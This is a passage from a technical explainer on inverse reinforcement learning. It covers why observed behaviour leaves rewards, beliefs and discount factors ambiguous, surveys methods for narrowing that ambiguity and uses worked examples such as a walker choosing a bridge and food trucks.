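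Two rewards given by the formula above, one using $v_1$ and the other $v_2$, differ by potential shaping with $\Phi = v_1 - v_2$, averaged over the possible next states. So shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity for the well-informed observer. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same in every state.

### A shaped reward in a changed environment

The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount future rewards chooses once between two actions. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state $x$, and action $b$ gives a reward of 2 and leads to state $y$. The task ends after one more step, which gives no reward.

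An observer adds 5 to the reward for reaching $x$ and subtracts 5 for leaving it. In a table with one reward per state and action, the added 5 raises the entry for $a$, which leads to $x$, from 1 to 6. The agent's behaviour doesn't change. Then someone alters the environment so that $a$ leads to $y$ as well.

| Reward function | Environment | Total for $a$ | Total for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | original | 1 | 2 |
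| Shaped | original | 6 − 5 = 1 | 2 |
| True | $a$ leads to $y$ | 1 | 2 |
| Shaped | $a$ leads to $y$ | 6 | 2 |

The agent keeps choosing $b$ 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, it would choose $a$ 98% of the time, because $a$ still earns the bonus but no longer leads to the state where the agent loses it again.

The observer could avoid this mistake by making the bonus depend on the next state, as $r(s,a,s')$, so that it disappears when $a$ stops leading to $x$. Potential shaping in this form preserves the best policies whatever the dynamics. But a reward that depends on the next state has more entries, and the data don't determine all of them. In the original environment $a$ never led to $y$, so the entry for that step could be 0 or 1,000.

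*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the transition probabilities for some states and actions change, even slightly, the old behaviour places no limit on their expected rewards in the new environment. Whatever number is chosen for each of them, some reward function gives exactly those numbers and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. So if an observer trains a robot in a slightly inaccurate simulator, the data alone can't guarantee that the inferred reward function will be right there. This is a worst-case result, and it depends on letting rewards vary with the next state.

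### How much ambiguity an application can tolerate

An observer who needs the reward for a particular application may not need to remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues compare the rewards that fit a source of data equally well with the rewards that produce the same result in an application. If every reward that fits the data produces the same result, the ambiguity does not matter for that application. They call a reward *partially identifiable* if unlimited data would narrow it down but not determine it.

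An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its objectives than one that doesn't. The walker who took the road on 73% of her trips revealed that her dislike of the bridge, $c$, was 4, because under softmax choice the frequency of the worse option depends on how much worse it is. If she had made no mistakes and always taken the road, the observer would have learned only that $c$ was at least 3. The same is true when people compare pairs of trajectories. With softmax noise and unlimited comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour, an observer can recover the reward for every possible step, whereas error-free comparisons reveal only how the stretches rank. I would not rely on this in practice, because it requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form.

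Within a single environment, any reward that fits softmax behaviour is good enough for most purposes. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that preserve each action's expected reward. Rewards that fit the same softmax behaviour differ only in these ways. The observer can therefore use any reward that fits to compare policies the agent has never tried, as long as the dynamics stay the same.

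### Keeping the whole set of rewards

An observer can keep every reward function that is consistent with the behaviour instead of picking one. These functions form the *feasible reward set*. For an agent that always acts optimally, Ng and Russell's inequalities define this set, and further observations add inequalities that shrink it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. For each demonstrator, someone declares a limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The observer keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. For example, if a driver with a limit of 1 takes route A and a driver with a limit of 2 takes route B, the observer keeps the rewards under which no route is better than A by more than 1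 or better than B by more than 2.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues show that the set is certain to shrink if the newcomer spends enough time, relative to their declared shortfall, on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the newcomer spends a fifth of the time on others, a shortfall below 0.2/50, or 0.004, guarantees that the set shrinks. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because the rewards add up to 1 over all pairs, so with 100 pairs the average reward is only 0.01.

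They also prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators spends its time much as an optimal agent would, and the declared shortfalls are small, then the optimal policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. Another theorem doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal, but it requires that at least one demonstrator's limit rules out each badly wrong reward, which is hard to check without knowing the optimal behaviour.

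The method relies on declared limits instead of assuming softmax choice. The observer rules out the true reward if any limit is too strict, but rules out few rewards if all the limits are generous. A constant reward also stays in the set no matter how many demonstrators are added, so an observer who needs a single answer must choose one by some other criterion.

### Fixing one reward in each state

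If the observer already knows the reward for one action in every state, the rest follow. Call that action $a_0$. Cao and colleagues' formula then becomes

$$v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_0)\, v(s') = r(s,a_0) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s).$$

This gives one linear equation and one unknown per state. The matrix $I - \gamma T_{a_0}$ is invertible, as in Ng and Russell, so the observer can solve for $v$ and use it to compute every other reward.

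The known rewards have to come from outside the data. In the example with $x$ and $y$, an observer who knows that $b$ has a reward of 2 and that the last step has a reward of 0 correctly infers that $a$ has a reward of 1. An observer who believes that leaving $x$ has a reward of $-5$ infers that $a$ has a reward of 6. Both sets of rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, so the data can't show which observer is right. Setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state, even as a convention, can change the predictions for a new environment in the same way.

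### Restricting the form of the reward

The observer can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. This assumption is partly testable, because most policies don't fit any such reward. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which a reward that does fit is unique up to a constant. If each action has only one possible result, the condition is that a chain of links connects every state to every other, where two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. Their condition corrects the one that Fu, Luo and Levine gave for adversarial IRL, which was unclear about the role of the actions.

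The condition fails for an animal that spends every day at one of several feeding sites and every night at one of several nests. It can reach any nest from any site, and any site from any nest, so the sites are linked to one another and so are the nests, but no site is linked to a nest. Adding $c$ to the reward of every site and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of every nest does not change the animal's behaviour. The observer can therefore learn which site and which nest the animal prefers, but not whether it would rather be feeding or sleeping.

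Other restrictions may leave more ambiguity than they seem to. Kalman's observer found a single weight $q$ for the reactor operator, but only after fixing the weight on effort and leaving out any term that multiplies temperature by heating. In a similar problem with random noise and softmax choice, Cao and colleagues allowed all quadratic rewards, and two numbers remained undetermined besides the constant.

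### Watching the agent in several environments

Once $a$ starts leading to $y$, an observer can reject the shaped reward as soon as the agent chooses, because that reward predicts the wrong action. Observing the same agent under different dynamics helps because one reward function has to explain both policies, which constrains the free values. Each environment gives a version of Cao and colleagues' formula, and setting the two equal produces $Nm$ linear equations for the $2N$ unknown values.

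Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank $2N - 1$, which leaves only that constant undetermined. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with $N = 18$ states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. In a grid of 100 squares, a difference in how often the agent's moves went astray, 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other, was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

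Observing an agent under two discount factors can replace observing it under two sets of dynamics, since the discount factor changes how much the future matters. Cao and colleagues tried this in a simulation with ten states, five actions and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25. The rewards they fitted to one policy reproduced the behaviour almost exactly but were wrong. When they fitted to both policies, they recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

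However, the observer has to know those discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports that, in a toy problem with two experts, each pair of discount factors tried had its own reward function that explained both policies.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports that about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, and nothing in the two experts' behaviour would have shown which ones.

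An observer who can design the environments can do better still. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely and watch what an optimal agent does in every state. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, and they ignored its scale and constant, since an agent paid in cents behaves like one paid in dollars. The experimenter proceeds as follows:

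1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, in each pair, which of the two to stay in. Keep the winners and repeat until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$.
3. Raise $\alpha$ where the agent gambles, lower it where the agent stays, and repeat until the agent is close to indifferent. A state worth $1 - \alpha$ on a scale from worst to best makes it exactly indifferent.

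Each experiment can include all the states at once. With 100 states, finding the best and worst takes about 14 experiments, and determining every reward to within 1% of the full range takes another seven.

Few experimenters have this much control over an agent's environment. Someone studying a mouse can move the walls of a maze but can't make a step to the left carry the mouse across the room. Amin and Singh therefore also give a method that repeatedly picks the maze guaranteed to cut the most from the feasible reward set. In their simulations, one square of a ten-by-ten grid was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even for the best single-maze estimate, the largest error averaged more than 5.

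All of these methods require the agent's reward to stay the same between environments and the agent to understand each new environment. The rat with the swapped levers did not meet the second requirement. The environments also have to differ enough, because if they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the inferred reward.

### Predictions that hold for every feasible reward

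Some predictions don't need any of these remedies. Suppose the agent choosing between $a$ and $b$ stays in the original environment but now receives a penalty of 2 for taking $b$. Under the true reward, $b$ is now worth 0 and $a$ is worth 1. The shaped reward gives the same totals. Adding a known penalty to any shaped version of the true reward gives a shaped version of the true reward with that penalty, so every reward that fits the softmax behaviour predicts the same response. The observer must know the size of the penalty on the scale of the agent's rewards.

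The true and shaped rewards predict different behaviour after a proportional change. If something halves the reward for $a$, the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5, and the agent should choose $a$ 18% of the time. The shaped reward falls from 6 to 3, and subtracting the 5 that shaping added leaves −2, which predicts 2%. The predictions differ because the size of a proportional change depends on the level of the reward, which the agent's behaviour does not determine.

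In some cases, an inferred reward still predicts the agent's policy when the dynamics change. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward compatible with the agent's behaviour in two environments gives the right policy in a third if and only if observing the agent in the third would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. Their rank test can check this in advance because the only information it needs about the third environment is its dynamics and discount factor.

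They tried it on a simulated grid where the wind pushes the agent around. The reward can't be identified however many environments the agent is observed in, because the wind changes regardless of what the agent does. The agent might enjoy an east wind for its own sake, but since it can't bring one about, this preference never affects its choices. After observing the agent under four different distributions of wind, they could still predict its policy under a new one. They got a similar result for a simulated firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Observing the firm in two environments with mild fluctuations was enough to predict its policy under much larger ones, although its reward remained ambiguous. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), they could recover it exactly.

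Failing to identify how much an agent likes the wind doesn't make predictions of its behaviour worse. But we may misjudge how well off the agent is, because two agents who act identically in every wind could enjoy their days very differently.

A decision about how to help an agent can also be right for every reward that fits its behaviour. If the walker knows the bridge is open, never makes mistakes and always takes the road, her dislike of the bridge could be any number from 3 upwards. Making the road easier would help her whatever the number is. Making the bridge more pleasant would help only if it brought her dislike below 3, and an observer who has only seen her take the road can't tell how much improvement that would need.

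## How a wrong or unknown world model changes the inferred objective

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the agent believes about the world, and even then many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Real observers rarely know this, so they can explain a choice by making different assumptions about what the agent wants, what it believes, or both.

### Dislike and doubt

The road is worth 6 to the walker. The bridge is worth $10p - 1 - c$, where $p$ is the probability she gives to its being open and $c$ is how much she dislikes crossing it. Under softmax choice with $\sigma = 1$, the logarithm of the odds that she takes the road is the difference between the two:

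$$6 - (10p - 1 - c) = 7 + c - 10p.$$

If she takes the road on 73% of her trips, this equals 1, and therefore

$$c = 10p - 6.$$

The observer who assumed $p = 1$ concluded that $c = 4$. Without that assumption, every pair of $p$ and $c$ on this line fits the agent's behaviour equally well, because lowering $p$ by 0.1 has the same effect on her choice as raising $c$ by 1. At $p = 0.6$ she doesn't mind the bridge, and at $p = 0.5$ she enjoys crossing it.

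The pairs make different predictions once $p$ or $c$ changes. Suppose the town puts up a sign at the fork saying that the bridge is open, and she believes it, so that $p$ becomes 1. Or suppose her beliefs stay the same but the town removes whatever makes the bridge unpleasant, so that $c$ becomes 0. The table shows how often she would take the road in each case.

| Walker | Before | With the sign | With a pleasant bridge |
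|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it is open, dislikes it ($p = 1$, $c = 4$) | 73% | 73% | 5% |
| Some doubt, some dislike ($p = 0.8$, $c = 2$) | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| Doubts it is open, doesn't mind it ($p = 0.6$, $c = 0$) | 73% | 5% | 73% |

Watching more trips under the old conditions would not help, because all three walkers take the road equally often. Watching a single trip with the sign up would help. If an observer starts out thinking that the first and last walkers are equally likely, and then sees the walker take the road with the sign up, dislike becomes about 15 times as likely as doubt.

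The same thing happens in any MDP. Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that fits a softmax policy for any choice of state values $v$, and its derivation doesn't require the transition function to match the agent's beliefs. An observer can therefore put in any transition function and get a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. With $v = 0$, the transition function drops out, so the reward $\log \pi$ fits under every world model. Behaviour in a single environment thus can't show that the assumed world model is wrong unless the observer limits which rewards are allowed. Such limits sometimes do expose a mistake, as when the engineer who used the wrong dynamics for the reactor operator found that no admissible cost function explained the operator's actions.

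### Counting the unknowns

The walker's observer has two unknowns, $p$ and $c$, and one observed frequency. Rawat and Rust make the same comparison for a whole MDP. An agent with $N$ states and $m$ actions has $Nm$ rewards and one discount factor. It also has $Nm(N-1)$ separate beliefs about transitions, since the probabilities of the $N$ possible next states must add up to 1. That makes $N^2m + 1$ unknowns, while a policy provides only $N(m-1)$ numbers.

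The five-by-five grid that Ng and Russell used has 100 rewards, 2,400 beliefs and one discount factor to infer, but the policy supplies only 75 numbers. Almost all of the unknowns are beliefs, so knowing the rewards helps much less than knowing the beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain that even the study of tennis serves, where the reward was hardly in doubt, had to restrict the form of the players' beliefs.

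The count exaggerates how independently real beliefs can vary. A driver who expects ice to be slippery at one junction probably expects the same at the next, so a few numbers may describe what she believes about every junction. But the observer has to choose which numbers to use, and can't tell from the data whether that choice was right.

### When beliefs match the facts

An observer who assumes rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs equal the true probabilities, can estimate all 2,400 unknown beliefs from records of what happened. Most studies pick a value for the discount factor, but Rawat and Rust report a proof by Abbring and Daljord (2020) that behaviour determines it under rational expectations and certain restrictions on the reward.

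An agent with rational expectations needs to know only the correct probabilities of future events, not which events will happen. This assumption is plausible when the agent makes the same decision often, sees the results quickly, and the environment stays the same. It fits, for example, a man who has replaced bus engines for years or a taxi driver in her own city.

It applies to some extent even to the walker. Suppose the bridge is always open, and her doubt is as firm as if she had found it open on three out of five visits. She crosses on 27% of her trips, so after about 110 trips she has crossed 30 more times and found it open every time. Her $p$ should then be 33/35, or about 0.94, and she should take the road only 8% of the time. If she still takes it on 73% of her trips, dislike is a better explanation than doubt.

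This argument fails for actions the agent avoids. A walker who never tries the bridge gets no evidence about it, so she may doubt it for the rest of her life. This is a serious problem for IRL because the observer learns about the reward by comparing what the agent chose with what it rejected, and experience does least to correct the agent's beliefs about the rejected actions. Experience also does little to correct beliefs about decisions that people make once or twice, such as buying a house, or the beliefs of an agent like the rat whose levers someone has just rewired.

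Sometimes the observer is wrong, as when Google's map marked a gate in Nottingham as private but drivers knew it was open. In the bridge example, if the walker believes $p$ and the observer assumes $\hat p$, the observer infers a dislike of $c + 10(\hat p - p)$, regardless of which of them is right.

### Information and options the observer does not see

An agent can know the right odds and still not know the current state of the world. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who models her as knowing the full state of the world has to find another reason for the trip, and may conclude that she wanted a walk. They also describe someone taking a drug widely known to be ineffective. He may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

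Observers can also misjudge which actions are available. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, an observer who wrongly thinks an agent can do something may infer that it strongly prefers not to. Suppose the bridge has a locked gate and the walker has no key. She takes the road every time, and an observer who doesn't know about the gate will conclude that she dislikes the bridge by at least 3. In MDP terms, the observer is wrong about the dynamics, because they think that choosing the bridge would take her across.

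An explanation that gets someone's objective wrong can predict her behaviour better than one that gets it right. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all 100, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal might make him wrong on more than one day. An algorithm that chooses between explanations by their accuracy could then conclude that she enjoys boring work. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, here what she does on day 100.

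The available data make this harder. Online services record short stretches of behaviour from many people, and even their longer records leave out what happens offline. A student's record may show months of reading course notes but nothing about the exam or the job she hoped to get.

### Bets on an outcome the agent cares about

Decision theorists found a similar problem in choices between bets. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with a unique probability for each state of the world. The uniqueness depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state.

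Robert Aumann questioned this assumption in a letter to Savage in 1971. His example was a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He thinks her chances are even, but he prefers to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him if she died.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. The bet on her survival is worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and the bet on the coin is worth $0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25) \approx 0.31$. An observer who assumes the prize is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he is 80% sure she will survive, which would explain this choice and every other choice he makes between bets for this prize.

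The general argument takes one line. Let $P(s)$ be the person's probability for state $s$ and $u(s,x)$ the utility of prize $x$ in that state. For any other probabilities $Q(s)$ that are positive in the same states,

$$P(s)\,u(s,x) = Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(s,x)\right].$$

Someone with probabilities $Q$ and the utilities in the brackets gives every bet the same expected utility as before, so they make the same choices. Choices alone therefore can't separate probabilities from utilities that depend on the state. The same problem arises in IRL when the reward depends on the next state, because a larger reward for reaching a state can offset a lower probability of reaching it.

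Assuming that utilities don't depend on the state solves the problem in theory, but may not be enough with a realistic amount of data. Helzner (2026) encountered this in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* while building a statistical model to measure how closely language models' choices follow expected utility. The model includes the probabilities an agent attaches to the outcomes of each option, the utilities of those outcomes, and a sensitivity parameter, which is the inverse of $\sigma$. Each outcome has the same utility wherever it occurs, with the worst fixed at 0 and the best at 1.

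Helzner first tried the model on simulated choices, for which the true values were known. The data determined the sensitivity well but left beliefs and utilities almost as uncertain as before, because both affect choices only through expected utility. For example, an option has an expected utility of 0.6 if the best outcome has a probability of 30% and a middling outcome, worth 0.6, has a probability of 50%. It has the same expected utility if the best outcome has a probability of 40% and the middling one is worth only 0.4. This trade-off is approximate, since one set of utilities has to explain the choices between many options, but it was close enough to prevent precise estimates of either beliefs or utilities.

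Offering gambles with stated probabilities identifies the utilities in principle, because the choices then depend only on utilities and sensitivity, not on beliefs. In the simulations, however, offering these gambles while keeping the total number of choices constant narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%. A standard check of the estimates, which examines one parameter at a time, also did not detect that beliefs and utilities were still confounded.

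Helzner then illustrated the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models from 2024, by having them prioritise insurance claims and choose between gambles on urns. The illustration compared only the models' sensitivity at different settings, so an auditor would need other evidence to learn what the models believed or valued.

### Small errors in the assumed dynamics

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) treated the agent's beliefs and the true dynamics as separate unknowns. At the time, they knew of no study of how robust IRL is to a wrong transition model. Skalse and Abate later proved that if an observer assumes anything but the exact transition function and discount factor, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one. They expected that a small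 error would still lead to similar policies, but their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) showed that this isn't guaranteed either.

To prove this, they needed a measure of how much two reward functions differ. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers and none of the preferences. Their measure, called STARC, works in three steps:

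1. For each reward function, consider all those that differ from it only by potential shaping or by changes that preserve each action's expected reward. Take the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum.
2. Rescale the result to have length 1, unless it is zero.
3. Halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. When the distance is small, an agent that pursues one reward function can lose only a little reward, as measured by the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

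Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer assumes one transition function and the agent acts on another, the observer cannot guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, however similar the two transition functions are. This holds for optimal, softmax and maximum causal entropy agents. By their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards. They call such rewards nearly orthogonal, meaning roughly unrelated, but orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. An error of 0.5 is still large, equal to the distance between having a preference and having none.

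One of their examples, slightly simplified here, shows how this happens. An agent on a grid whose edges wrap around can step up, down, left or right. The floor is firm, but the agent believes it is slippery. It expects a step right to take it right, up-right or down-right, each with probability one third, and likewise for the other directions. We consider two possible reward functions.

| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
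|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor that the agent imagines, choosing right earns 1 on average under both reward functions, choosing left earns −1, and choosing up or down earns 0. The agent therefore behaves the same way whichever reward it has. On the real floor it never slips, so A rewards going right and B rewards going left, and the distance between them is 1. Whatever reward the observer infers from this behaviour will be at least 0.5 away from one of them. An observer who assumes that the agent knows it won't slip will conclude that it likes going right, which is the opposite of the truth if its reward is B.

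The less the agent expects to slip, the more extreme reward B has to be. If it expects to slip on only 2% of its steps, a diagonal slip to the right has to be worth 99 instead of 2. This makes the theorem less alarming than it sounds. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, it is a worst-case result, so one pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if the observer would do well with nearly all the others.

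Extreme rewards for rare events are sometimes realistic. A driver on a mountain road cares vastly more about skidding over the edge than about arriving a minute late. If she thinks the chance of a skid is one in a thousand but the observer assumes it is one in ten thousand, the observer may badly misjudge how much she minds being late.

### A wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate proved the same result for two different discount factors, again however close they are, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next. The cause is potential shaping. Suppose it adds 95 to the agent's reward for entering a state and subtracts 100 when the agent leaves one step later. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the subtraction is worth 95 at the time of entry, so the two cancel and the agent's choices don't change. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the subtraction is worth only 90, so entering the state becomes more attractive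 by 5. If both amounts are ten times as large, it becomes more attractive by 50.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 behaves the same whether or not its reward function contains loans like these. An observer who assumes 0.9 can't rule the loans out, and they could completely change the ranking of policies. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, and Skalse and Abate note that researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

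A wrong value for $\sigma$ does much less harm. It changes the scale of the inferred reward, but the ranking of policies stays the same. The observer who assumed $\sigma = 2$ instead of 1 put the walker's dislike of the bridge at 5 instead of 4, and the road ranks above the bridge in both cases.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer's mistake about how an agent discounts, using an example that needs no extreme rewards. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and finishing earlier is slightly better. If she discounted consistently and made no mistakes, she would finish it on the first day or never. One observer assumed that Alice was optimal apart from softmax noise, while another also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to the immediate present and so keep putting things off.

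After Alice had waited six days, the first observer was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she did the task on the last day, this observer's estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because the observer now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second observer never became confident that she didn't care.

### Limiting the possible rewards

The theorems about transition functions and discount factors place no restriction on the agent's reward function. If the observer can rule out some reward functions in advance, the theorems' conclusions may not hold. Skalse and Abate give an extreme case in which only one transition in the environment carries a reward. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm.

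The walker's observer also benefits from prior knowledge. Every reward except $c$, her dislike of the bridge, is known, so the error in $c$ is ten times the error in $p$. If she believes $p = 0.95$ and the observer assumes $p = 1$, the estimate of $c$ is off by only 0.5. For the walker who believed $p = 0.6$ and didn't mind the bridge, it was off by 4. Her true reward makes an open bridge worth 9 and the road worth 6, but the inferred reward makes the open bridge worth only 5, so a helper who relied on it would keep sending her by road even when the bridge is open.

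## Methods that infer beliefs and objectives together

An observer who knows only how often the walker takes the road needs stronger assumptions or more evidence to infer both her beliefs and her objective. It would help to know what she could see when she chose, how she behaves in a situation where her reward is known, or how her behaviour changes with experience.

### Inverse planning and the food trucks

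Cognitive scientists started with an easier problem, in which the agent's beliefs are correct and the observer has to infer only its goal. In "Action Understanding as Inverse Planning" (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of an agent moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, and asked which goal it was heading for. They compared the answers with a Bayesian model,

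$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{goal}),$$

in which the agent knows the maze and uses softmax choice. The layout of the maze affects how much a movement reveals. If the agent walks around the end of a solid wall, the detour says little about which of the goals behind the wall it wants, because it would have to make the detour for any of them. If the wall has a gap that leads straight to one goal, walking past the gap is evidence against that goal. The model matched people's judgements closely when it allowed the agent to change its mind on the way.

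In 2011, the same researchers studied an agent who can't see everything. In their example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck appears.

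When he turns back, he has seen both trucks, so the observer doesn't need to guess what he believes. He prefers Korean food to Lebanese. When he first walked past the Korean truck, he must have hoped for something better, and that can only be the Mexican truck. Suppose the walk between the spots costs him 1 each way, Korean food is worth $K$ to him and Mexican food $M$, and he thinks the Mexican truck is in the far spot with probability $p$. Walking on is better than stopping if

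$$p(M-1) + (1-p)(K-2) > K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p\,(M-K+1) > 2.$$

If Mexican food is worth 3 more to him than Korean, he must have thought the truck was more than 50% likely to be there. If it is worth 9 more, anything above 20% was enough. We can therefore infer the order of his preferences from his walk, but not how strongly he prefers Mexican food, because a stronger preference combined with less confidence could explain the same walk.

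The researchers' model, called *Bayesian theory of mind*, gives a probability to every combination of an initial belief $b$ and a reward function $r$:

$$P(b, r \mid \text{path}) \;\propto\; P(\text{path} \mid b, r)\, P(b)\, P(r).$$

To compute the probability of a path, the method updates the student's belief with Bayes' rule each time something new comes into view. The observer must therefore know the map and what the student can see from each point on it.

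Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. Their average ratings correlated with the model's inferences at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. In a 2017 study with Julian Jara-Ettinger, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.91. A version of the model that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are predicted the desire ratings less well.

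These correlations are good evidence about how people interpret one another, but they don't show that the interpretations are right, because the student was an animation with no real desires to check them against. The researchers also specified the model's three trucks, two parking spots and short list of possible beliefs in advance. *AutoToM*, a method from 2025, instead has a language model propose which beliefs and goals to consider and estimate the probabilities. This makes inverse planning usable in situations nobody has modelled by hand, but the answers depend on the language model's predictions of how people behave.

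### False beliefs and temptation

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman added a second kind of error, hyperbolic discounting, in "Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" (2016). Their agents may have false beliefs and may also give extra weight to immediate rewards. Naive discounters don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, while sophisticated ones do and plan around it.

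In one of their scenarios, a person chooses where to eat, with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops nearby. Suppose a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its full amount. Suppose also that a doughnut gives her a reward of 10 at once and −8 one step later, while a meal at the café gives her 10.

| Plan | Steps | Value when she sets out |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 2 | 1.33 |
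| Doughnut shop on the way to the café | 3 | 0.90 |
| Café, by the short route past the doughnut shop | 5 | 1.67 |
| Café, by a longer route | 6 | 1.43 |

A naive agent sets out for the café by the short route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she reaches the shop's door, a doughnut is worth $10 - 8/2 = 6$ to her and the café, two steps further away, is worth 3.33, so she goes into the shop. A sophisticated agent predicts that she would go in, so she takes the longer route.

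An observer who assumes that the naive agent discounts consistently will conclude that she wanted a doughnut, but will struggle to explain why she didn't go to the nearer shop. She may have been tempted on the way, or she may not know that the nearer shop exists. The model assigns probabilities to these explanations and to her possible preferences together. A single walk may not provide enough evidence to decide between the explanations, in which case the result depends heavily on the priors.

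Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman also asked people to interpret the same choices. Like the model, people often attributed the choices to systematic mistakes, and they seemed to take those mistakes into account when judging what the agent preferred. As in the food-truck studies, this compares the model's inferences with those of other observers. The model can detect only the errors its designers included, so an agent with some other bias will appear to have unusual preferences or beliefs.

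### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Herman and colleagues wanted to infer the agent's reward $r$, its world model $\hat T$ and the true dynamics $T$ from the same demonstrations. Their method looks for the combination that maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \Big[ \log \pi(a \mid s;\, r, \hat T) + \log T(s' \mid s,a) \Big],$$

where the sum runs over all the recorded steps. The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs explain the actions, and the second how well the true dynamics explain what happened next. The beliefs appear only in the first term, so nothing ties them to the facts. For the walker, this leaves the observer with the same choice between dislike and doubt as before.

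In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knows the true dynamics, so $\hat T$ and $T$ are the same. The expert's actions then help the observer learn how the world works. They simulated an agent crossing terrain taken from a satellite image, where its moves succeed 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in the forest. An agent that keeps detouring around the forest gives the observer evidence about how hard the forest is to cross, even though the observer rarely sees it try.

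The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the expert's behaviour than two methods that estimated the dynamics separately. Its inferred reward and dynamics also transferred better to a second satellite image. None of the simulated experts had mistaken beliefs, so the results don't show that the method can detect such beliefs.

One way to connect beliefs to the facts without making them identical is to assume that they are probably accurate. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, maximise

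$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \Big[ \log \pi(a \mid s;\, r, \hat T) + \lambda \log \hat T(s' \mid s,a) \Big].$$

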